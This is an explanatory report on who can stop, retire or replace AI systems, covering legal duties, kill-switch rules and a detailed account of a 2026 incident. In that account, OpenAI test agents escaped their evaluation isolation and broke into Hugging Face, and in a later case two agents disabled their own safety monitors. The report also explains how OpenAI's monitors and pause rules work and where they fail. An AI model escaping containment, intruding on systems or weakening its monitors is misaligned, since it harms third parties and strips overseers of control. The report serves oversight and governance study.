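# Who can interrupt, retire or replace an AI system, and how its successor inherits its failures

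## What does it take to interrupt, retire or replace an AI system?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of a trained model and the software, computers and accounts it runs on and works through. An organisation may stop a system because a newer model does the job better, because a fault turns up after release, or because the system starts doing damage that somebody has to halt within minutes. Interrupting a system means stopping it while it runs, with the option of starting it again. Retiring it means ending its service for good. Replacing it means handing its work to a successor. Replacement sometimes includes a rollback, which is a return to the earlier version when the successor turns out worse.

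The power to interrupt, retire or replace an AI system is split. One firm usually builds the model, another organisation uses it, a third may own the computers, and public authorities have powers over some of them. If one of them stops its part, the activity can continue elsewhere, so it matters exactly what someone is trying to stop.

### Model, running copy, agent, service

A model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces through training. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable computers can run the model. Running it to produce outputs or actions is called inference. A developer with many customers runs many copies at once, so shutting down one copy doesn't stop the others.

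An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a mailbox or a booking system, so that it can take a series of actions on its own. Stopping one involves both the model and the program that carries out its requests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, explains that a model asked to send an email only produces a request. A separate program, which holds the password to the mail account, sends the email, and the two ordinarily run on different firms' servers. The program may still carry out instructions it has already received after the model is stopped, while stopping only the program leaves the model answering everyone else. Perez counts at least six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the program's connections to its tools, the server under the program, the servers under the model, the processors, and the electricity supply.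 Typically, no single company controls them all.

Other firms also build products on popular models, and their software keeps running after the model is retired. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications that had lost their model and found that some failed silently, catching the error and presenting it as if the model had written it.

### The parties

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has names for two of them. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. In everyday terms that is the developer. A "deployer" is a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, private use excepted. A firm that builds a product on somebody else's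 model is a provider in its turn, so a single product can have two. (This is the wording from before an amending law of July 2026.)

The end user is the person at the keyboard, who can usually close a window and not much else.

The cloud host rents computers to the other parties. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that governments should enlist these firms to help enforce AI rules, since a host can limit a customer's computing power or disable a system outright. A host has billing records and basic technical data about how customers use its hardware, probably enough to tell training from inference, but it cannot check the details of a customer's work without access to the customer's code and data. Some large developers run their own data centres and so act as their own hosts.

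Regulators act under a particular statute, while governments may also invoke other grounds, such as national security. The power of each to order a shutdown varies by country.

### From throttling to deletion

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of what a developer can do about a dangerous model already in use. The measures range from blocking individual users and capping the number of requests to pulling the model from the market, cutting its power and destroying it. The table below arranges similar measures from the mildest to the most final. Its account of what each measure leaves running is based partly on Perez.

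| Measure | What it does | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Caps requests or outputs per hour | Everything, more slowly |
| Disable one capability | Removes a tool, or filters one kind of output | The model and its other tools |
| Suspend an account | Cuts off one user or customer | The model for all other customers; the suspended customer's own program |
| Stop inference | Ends all answers from the model | Agents' programs, with instructions already received |
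| Withdraw | Ends further supply | Systems that customers already have |
| Recall | Takes the system back from customers, or disables it | Any copy the supplier cannot reach |
| Retire | Ends service for good | Customers' software that still calls the model; often the stored weights |
| Delete the weights | Destroys the developer's file | Copies in other hands; later models made from it |

The Act distinguishes between withdrawal and recall, two terms from product law. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies to a system that deployers already have, and aims at returning it to the provider or "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. The difference nearly disappears for a model that customers reach only over the internet, because the developer can end new sales and existing use at the same moment, but it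 still matters when a customer holds a copy.

The milder measures need finer controls. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Without the right controls, a narrow stop becomes a broad one. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress the following month, would require frontier developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

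A measure's place in the table is a poor guide to how much disruption it causes. Retiring a model with a year's notice may disrupt nobody, while an hour without inference can break every product built on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models once they are deeply integrated into customers' operations, where a shutdown could cause deaths in some industries.

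No measure in the table reverses what the system has already done. Messages have been sent, payments have been made, and altered records stay altered until somebody corrects them. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed systems leave behind, adds slower-fading effects: biased decisions that still stand and staff routines still built around the system.

### Four conditions for a stop

According to Perez, the party with legal authority to halt an agent may lack the technical capacity to do so, the party best placed to see the danger may have neither, and the party earning money from the system may not want to interrupt it. Interruption therefore requires someone to know of the problem, have the authority to act, have the technical means, and be able to bear the consequences of stopping. Several people can meet these conditions together, but only if they can reach one another in time.

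Interrupting a harmful AI system depends on knowing which system is causing the harm, and this requirement is easy to underrate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, but could defend only its own side. OpenAI could have switched the agents off, but it took four more days to trace the intrusion to them.

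There is some rough evidence on the other conditions. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and settled many of their disagreements by hand. Of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept, 972 (about 80%) involved no stop. None of these counted as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of them, a stop was available and nobody used it. The other 632 lacked either the legal or institutional authority for a stop (506 cases) or the technology (126).

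The balance is reversed for systems that act on their own. The technology was missing in 30 of 35 such cases, but most of those 30 were vehicles and robots and only six were software agents, so they provide little evidence about office software.

The headline figure also calls for caution. The database collects things that went wrong, so it may omit cases where stopping a system prevented harm. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, and changed five. The large share attributed to missing authority depends heavily on a decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Even so, I think it is fairly safe to conclude that a working off-switch is often not enough.

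The last condition is willingness to stop the system, which may have been missing in the 340 cases where a stop went unused. Perez's figures do not show why people held back, but stopping a system can lose revenue, leave customers without a service, and bring blame for a false alarm. Aviation has a well-measured parallel. Pilots are able and required to break off an unstable landing approach and go around, but they do so in only about 3% of cases.

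### A hospital on a Sunday night

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to book its operating theatres. The agent's program runs on a rented cloud server and calls a model on the developer's servers. At 10:40 on a Sunday night, the agent begins moving Monday's operations to later dates and texting the patients not to come. Every change is a valid booking, so no alarm goes off. A nurse preparing a patient for the first operation notices that it is no longer on the list.

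| Party | Knows? | Has authority? | Has the means? | Can bear the consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night nurse (end user) | Yes | No | No, can only correct single bookings | No |
| Duty manager (deployer) | Once the nurse rings | Yes | No | Yes, if staff can work from a paper list |
| On-call technician (deployer) | Once the manager rings | Only for crashes, and nothing has crashed | Yes | Not alone |
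| Developer | No, the requests look ordinary | Yes, under its contract | Yes, for its model | For one account; hardly for all customers |
| Cloud host | No, it sees normal use of a server | Under its terms of service | Yes, for the server | Doubtful, other hospital software may share the server |
| Regulator or government | No, until a report arrives | Perhaps, later | No, it must order somebody else to act | Yes |

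Nobody in the table has all four, but the nurse, the manager and the technician do together, provided that the nurse knows whom to call and the manager believes the nurse. If there is no paper list, leaving the agent on until morning may look like the cautious choice.

The technician's best option is to revoke the agent's access to the booking system and the text-message service. If the developer suspended the hospital's account instead, the program could still carry out instructions it had already received, and any other hospital tool on that account would fail. Cutting the server's power is worse because it can corrupt the logs that show which patients got a text. In every case, someone still has to phone those patients before they make other plans for Monday.

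The hospital can easily close most of its internal gaps beforehand by giving the night technician written authority, testing the switch, and printing the theatre list every evening. O'Brien and colleagues ask developers to prepare in a similar way, by agreeing on fallbacks with their customers before any interruption and giving priority to those whose work is critical to safety. On Monday the hospital may also want last month's version of the agent back, which is possible only if the developer still runs the older model.

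### Why nobody can recall published weights

The hospital might instead download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to copy, and run it on its own machines. Sunday night would then be simpler, because the technician could stop the model as well as the program. But the developer could not stop it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that after publication a developer can no longer observe or trace what people do with the model. If the fault were in the model itself, every other user would have it too, and the developer would have no list of who they are.

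*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the model's weights and people were downloading them more than 3 million times a month.

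Withdrawal fails because the developer is no longer the only supplier. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers that a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a determined one can find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. Recall fails because every holder would have to cooperate. A corrected version doesn't solve this, since users can ignore it and remove safeguards from the version they have. An authority could still order a recall under the Act, which defines recall to include any measure "aiming" at return or disablement, and the developer could comply in good faith while most copies kept running.

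The use of the largest open models can still be restricted to some extent, because running them takes expertise and a great deal of hardware. Many users would have to rent that hardware, and a cloud host could refuse them. But the host would first have to recognise the model, and Heim and colleagues found that hosts could not verify details of that kind without inspecting the customer's code and data. The hospital would not need a host for a model small enough to run on its own machines.

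## Who inside a company can stop a running system, and do they act in time?

Many companies monitor their AI systems closely but have given nobody the power to stop one. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, the executive who runs AI governance at the software company Adobe writes that firms have built model registers, dashboards, risk councils and compliance teams. The executive argues that in most of these firms, nobody has the standing to announce that a model is being turned off. Ethics officers and governance councils can flag a problem or recommend a stop, but the decision generally lies with someone whose main job is shipping products and hitting revenue targets.

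That essay rests on experience rather than data, but a little data exists for banks. *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026) reports a survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72% of whom named either kill-switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. The figure combines two answers, and both writers work for Wolters Kluwer, which ran the survey and sells compliance services. The survey is therefore weak evidence, though it is consistent with the essay.

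The practical advice is more useful than the numbers. Adobe gave every AI system a named owner and set up a steering committee that reports to the trust and security organisation, so that the person who can reject a system does not work for someone who benefits from its approval. Duffus and May add that a bank's named owner has no real power over a supplier's system unless the contract grants it. They also want a tested fallback, because managers who cannot run the business without a model will not switch it off.

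OpenAI took weeks to stop its own agents in the summer of 2026, even though a developer should find it easier than a bank to stop a system. OpenAI held the weights, employed the people who understood them, and could halt an internal test without cutting off any customers.

### OpenAI's stop decisions, May to July 2026

OpenAI was training and testing several research models that it did not intend to release. Some of the tests measured how well the models could break into computer systems, and OpenAI ran these tests in an isolated environment with some of its usual safeguards off. Agents got around the isolation and broke into Hugging Face in July. Stopping a system requires knowledge, authority, means and the ability to bear the consequences, and at most of the dates below, one of these four conditions was missing.

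In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw signs that agents were getting around their isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related security incident in July still did not grasp the significance of what that team had seen. The team's knowledge had therefore not reached the people who could order a stop.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* recounts that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. This date is the hardest to classify. The responders had found the right evaluation, and stopping it would have delayed some research. They probably didn't know that a colleague's team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier, and they may also have lacked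 clear authority. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the on-call staff "advised" against a stop, which leaves it unclear who would have decided if they had advised stopping.

An internal service failed under heavy traffic from agents late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found a serious compromise, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the holes they had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. This time people had both the authority and the means to intervene, and they used them. But the responders repaired software when the model's behavior was also part of the problem, and they did not know what the other team had seen in May. Agents were on the internet again within about a day of the restart.

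The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Several layers of the company's security raised signals, but nobody gave them enough priority or connected them during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face contained the intrusion but had no authority over the agents, and it still did not know whose they were when it went public on 16 July, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. OpenAI could have stopped the agents but did not know it needed to. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

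On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, about activity against OpenAI's own systems, and staff began stopping evaluation runs that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed the match. OpenAI told Hugging Face, blocked any further runs of the evaluation, and made its involvement public a day later.

From this point all four conditions were met, but the shutdown still took ten days. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents gained further access at 16:50, nearly five hours later. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July it ended training and inference for the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another saved version still in light use. To fully stop a model it knows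 is dangerous, a company also needs to know every place the model is running.

All three of OpenAI's alerts fell on a Saturday or a Sunday. That may be chance, but a stop that requires the right people to talk to one another is harder to arrange at a weekend. After its security incident, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a severe signal now pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

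Nearly everything known about the decisions of May, June and early July comes from OpenAI. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two outside groups OpenAI asked to investigate looked only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. That is easier to say in hindsight, because the staff on call on 27 June had one alert in front of them and could not know that it was the one that mattered. Other developers need to solve the same problem, since Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had broken into real systems during testing.

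### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor with several stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated reviewers, which examine the model's reasoning, tool use and whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Since August, OpenAI has expected the people on call to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

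Importantly, the new rule requires an evaluation to pause after a severe alert unless somebody can show that the alert is mistaken. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody found sufficient reason to stop it. The responders had traced that alert to real activity by real agents, so they could hardly have shown that it was mistaken. Under the new rule they would have had to pause if the alert counted as severe. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how OpenAI grades its alerts, and in August it was still developing the framework for that.

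The rule is slower than its name suggests. The alert can take up to 30 minutes and the decision another 30, so about an hour can pass between the first detection and the pause. OpenAI also expects its responders to carry out the pause themselves, and the software does not do it automatically.

OpenAI has some evidence that the monitor works. When it replayed the recorded activity from July, the monitor would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents got out and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That result is unsurprising, because OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to make its monitoring better at spotting similar behaviour. A new case from September is more persuasive. When a research model in training got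 onto the internet, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, whereas the comparable delay in July had been days.

Part of the improvement comes from monitoring more of the work. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents and many of its large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but not the evaluations from which the agents escaped. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident, the company now requires monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

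OpenAI has one of the largest safety staffs in the industry, but it had not settled the question that the Adobe executive asked of ordinary companies either. Its plan of action after the event includes clearer rules on who may pause or terminate a run, who may isolate a system and who approves a restart.

### Pausing when the alert is probably false

Requiring staff to pause a system whenever they are unsure can be the right rule, even though they will pause it often and most of the pauses will turn out to be unnecessary.

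Suppose that one run in 1,000 has a serious problem. A monitor raises an alert in 90% of the runs that have one, and also, wrongly, in 2% of the runs that don't. Out of 100,000 runs the results would be:

| | Serious problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| No alert | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts (about 4.3%) are correct, which means about 22 false alerts for each true one. The monitor is fairly accurate, catching 90% of bad runs and wrongly flagging 2% of sound ones, but bad runs are so rare that most alerts are still false.

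Suppose that a pause costs $200,000, that a problem left running costs $50 million, and that a pause made in time avoids the whole loss. If *p* is the chance that an alert is right, carrying on costs *p* × $50 million on average, while pausing always costs $200,000. Pausing is cheaper whenever *p* is above $200,000 ÷ $50 million, or 0.4%. If alerts are right 4.3% of the time, which is more than ten times that threshold, carrying on after an average alert saves $200,000 but costs about $2.2 million in expected damage.

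Over all 100,000 runs, pausing at every alert costs about $418 million, and the ten problems that the monitor misses cost a further $500 million. Never pausing costs $5 billion. The conclusion holds even with large errors in the assumptions. With the same monitor and costs, pausing would still save money if only one run in 11,000 had a problem. It makes sense not to pause runs without an alert, because each has only about a 0.01% chance of being bad, far below the level that would justify a pause.

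The person who answers the alerts sees none of this. After 20 alerts, there is about a 41% chance that none of them was real. Each false alert stopped a colleague's experiment for no reason, and the colleague probably complained. When a pause does prevent a disaster, there is little to show for it. After some months, quickly dismissing an alert feels like experience, and because doing so is right 96% of the time, the habit is very hard to correct from inside. If staff came to dismiss half of all alerts, true and false alike, they would save about $209 million in pause costs but allow $2.25 billion in damage.

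Telling staff to take alerts seriously is unlikely to fix this, but fewer false alarms would. If the monitor raised a false alert in 0.2% of sound runs instead of 2%, nearly a third of its alerts would be right, and staff would take them seriously. The half hour in OpenAI's rule has some of the same effect, because responders can dismiss obvious false alarms before anyone pauses a run.

Real alerts can be much rarer than in the example. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents examined tens of millions of sessions in the five months to March 2026. It produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. That is six or seven alerts a day, which a small team can read with care. Problems may be scarce, or the monitor may be missing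 them. IT Brief UK reports OpenAI's admission that it cannot yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses problems in open-ended, real-world work, so nobody has a measured figure to replace the example's 90%.

### Whether to take the person out of the decision

OpenAI says it aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In September it sent two members of Congress a letter saying that its engineers were building automated shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI is building ‘automated shutdown’ capabilities for AI tools*. The letter did not include the logs the members had asked for. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that people still decided whether to shut a system down at that point. As an intermediate step, OpenAI is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when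 the staff it has paged do not respond.

The main reason to automate the decision to stop a system is speed. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and on 19 July agents were still gaining access nearly five hours after the alert. Half an hour of human deliberation is a long time when software works at that pace. An automatic stop also works when staff are asleep, tired of false alarms or worried about annoying the research team.

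The simplest objection to pausing at every alert is the cost, which in the example above is the full $418 million. If people could clear nine in ten of the false alerts within the half hour allowed for review, without ever clearing a true one, the cost would fall to about $58 million. That would save $360 million, or about $4 million for each of the 90 real problems that the monitor catches. Human review is therefore worth having only if half an hour's delay adds less than about $4 million to the damage from a real problem. The disagreement is largely about how fast harm grows, which differs from system to system. A chatbot that has begun to give slightly worse advice can keep running until a person reviews the alert, but an agent that is collecting passwords needs to be paused immediately.

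Another objection is that an automatic stop can only respond to what its monitor detects. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). This is a good argument for keeping people who check systems without waiting for an alert, as the internal team apparently did in late May, but a weaker one for making an automatic stop wait for their approval.

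Software can also pause the work and leave a human to decide whether it resumes. OpenAI has built a monitor that does this for an internal model that works for long periods on one task. The monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions from its own use in which the model had earlier misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity.

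For internal training and testing, this arrangement looks better than either alternative. A false pause delays the developer somewhat, but nobody outside depends on the run, and the person can think after the danger has stopped growing. Whether to restart is still a serious decision for that person. On 7 July OpenAI restarted its evaluations, relying on repairs that turned out to be incomplete, and the worst of the incident followed.

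The same reasoning does not apply to a service that customers rely on. An automatic stop that cut off a hospital's booking agent, or every customer of a popular model, could do more harm than the fault that triggered it. The stop would need to be narrow, perhaps limited to one account or one tool, and the customer would need to have a fallback before anyone let software trigger it.

### OpenAI's pauses after the incident

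The people on call decide whether to stop a single evaluation. In the weeks after the incident, OpenAI also paused whole areas of its research, which is a decision for a company's leaders.

| Pause | Trigger | What OpenAI stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | The Hugging Face incident | Frontier models running in research clusters where they could execute code or use internet tools | Different for each kind of work |
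| August | The incident, and early signs that the forthcoming model Astra might have dangerous cyber skills | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| September | A research model in training reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal inference for its frontier models | 11 days |

OpenAI's August pause was only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, but the largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, after the two weeks had ended. OpenAI used the time to harden its research systems, extend its monitoring and move staff to safety work. It said the cost and the delay to its research were great.

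OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a broader reason than the July incident. The newsletter thezvi quotes him telling a journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably behave as OpenAI intended, and that it was "a good time to slow down".

OpenAI ended its September pause by resuming training on 1 October, which it announced on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They succeeded through flaws that OpenAI had not known about and then repaired. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the company's summary that its tests found no easy way for the agents to get online while staying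 hidden from its monitoring. That is a modest standard for a restart. OpenAI claimed only that agents could not easily get out unseen, so the restart relies heavily on the monitors and on the people who respond to their alerts.

OpenAI made all these decisions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees both. That is close to the structure the Adobe executive warned about, in which the safety side advises and the people responsible for the business decide whether to stop a system. In this case they did stop systems, at real expense, and by September they were doing so more readily. In June an alert had not been enough to halt one evaluation. In September a breach that staff were reviewing within 20 minutes led to an 11-day halt across the company's most advanced models. But they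 acted after a public disaster, with state attorneys general and Congress asking questions. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, and the company itself decides what counts as unacceptable.

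## What must the law's "human overseer" be able to do?

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause its systems and when to resume. The EU AI Act will leave less of that choice to firms that supply or use "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, assessing credit and helping the police. These firms will have to arrange in advance for someone who can override or stop the system. Article 14 covers the system's design, Article 26 the deployer's staff, and Article 20 what the provider must do about a defective system it has already supplied.

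These duties concern systems supplied for use. They would not have covered the unreleased research models that OpenAI was testing in July 2026.

### Five abilities the provider must build in

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency, a use the Act treats as high-risk. According to *Article 14*, the European Commission's official page on that provision, the system must be supplied to the hospital in a form that lets the human overseer do five things. The right-hand column applies them to a triage nurse.

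| The overseer must be able to | For the triage nurse |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that its training data included few children, and noticing when children rank oddly low |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Looking at the patient as well as the ranking, even after a hundred good rankings |
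| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a low score means "not urgent" or "not sure" |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Moving a patient up the list |
| Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | Switching the ranking off while the list of waiting patients stays readable |

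The last ability requires more than an off-switch. If the system halts halfway through reordering the list, the nurse may be worse off than before, so the provider has to work out in advance how it can halt safely. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system effectively for as long as it is in use, so a triage system that runs all night presumably needs someone on the night shift to oversee it.

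Providers must give overseers the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and they may either build a safeguard into the system or specify one for the deployer to put in place. A written shutdown procedure could therefore be enough.

The hospital's booking agent, which moved operations on a Sunday night, would probably not be covered by any of these requirements. A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that this excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as service efficiency, automation or convenience. The test is what the provider intends the system to do, so a booking agent can delay an urgent operation without counting as high-risk.

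### The deployer suspends, the provider corrects

A nurse overseeing an AI system needs the authority to stop it as well as a stop button. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months, which helps anyone who later investigates a failure.

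Deployers also have a duty to stop. If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk, as defined in Article 79, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. It does not need proof or an actual injury. The duty resembles OpenAI's 30-minute rule in treating doubt as a reason to stop, but the Act sets no deadline in minutes and leaves the deployer to judge whether it has enough reason.

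The European Commission's *Article 20* sets a different trigger for providers. If a provider has reason to consider that a system it has supplied does not comply with the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, "as appropriate", and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and notify the authorities. The provider initially chooses which remedy to use, and a correction may be enough.

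Of the four conditions for a stop, Article 14 deals with knowledge and means, and Article 26 with authority. Neither covers the fourth, the consequences of stopping, in much detail. A nurse who switches off the triage system on a busy night needs enough colleagues to rank patients by hand, and needs to know that a false alarm won't lead to a reprimand. The "necessary support" required by Article 26 might cover both, but the article does not specify either.

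### When the duties begin

None of these three duties applied in 2026. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of the high-risk rules were due to start. It delayed those rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it delayed them until 2 August 2028. The Parliament and Council attributed the delay to unprepared technical standards and national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

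The rules also exempt systems that are already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a government ministry and a private firm buy the same recruitment software in November 2027, the ministry must have proper oversight by August 2030, but the firm may never need it if the design stays much the same. The firm then has a reason to keep the old software, because the duties would apply to a replacement.

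### Who holds the switch in trading and in weapons

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they are connected to. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the others.

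Traders asked whether "kill functionality" meant a literal button. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, replied in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may combine several switches and procedures, provided that "a single decision" can cancel all the orders or any subset. This is a useful standard for AI agents, which also run across several companies' machines. A hospital would not meet it if it had to call three suppliers and persuade each of them to stop an agent.

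The regulation is also more specific than the AI Act about staff. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. Risk and compliance staff need the skill to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders. Each year the firm must test whether its controls, including the kill function, can withstand heavy traffic. Part of the test uses twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

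If the firm's own switch fails, the trading venue can serve as a backup. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, including when the member asks because a technical problem prevents it from cancelling them itself, or after the market operator or an authority has suspended trading. AI agents have no general equivalent, although a cloud host could play a similar role.

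The US market access rule relies more on limits that people set in advance and software enforces than on anyone pressing a switch. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above preset credit limits, orders of implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. It does not mention a kill switch. The financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a client cannot loosen them, and the broker's chief executive must certify every year that all the controls comply with the rule.

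Weapons rules combine both approaches. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires the controls of weapons with autonomous functions to include clear procedures for trained operators to switch those functions on and off. A weapon that cannot keep to the time, area and other limits of its mission must end the engagement or ask its operator before continuing, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported.

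| Rule | Who holds the switch | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People whom the deployer assigns | The high-risk system |
| EU rule for trading firms | The firm, with compliance staff able to reach the switch | Its unexecuted orders |
| EU rule for trading venues | The venue | A member's unexecuted orders |
| US market access rule | The broker, through automatic limits | Bad orders before they reach the market |
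| US Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators, and the weapon's own limits | A function or an engagement |

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force, but it does not require a human decision before every strike. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping that ambiguous phrase from the 2012 version. It also pointed out that the United States loses exclusive control over such weapons once it sells them abroad, so another country's operators will decide whether to switch them off.

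Military practice is moving towards having operators mainly stop actions rather than start them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in place of systems in which a person starts each action. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* adds that a presidential memorandum of June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, so the 2023 wording may change. The shift to monitoring matters because an operator's inattention delays an action that the operator must start, but lets it go ahead if the operator only monitors.

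### Newer laws, and a Californian bill that failed

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, bans people from obstructing or disabling the human mechanisms that control AI. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, an opinion article, suggests that a company might break this law by letting its staff's judgment weaken through over-reliance on AI. That seems a stretch, since obstructing and disabling sound like actions rather than omissions. The ban better fits a manager who disconnects a stop button because it keeps interrupting production.

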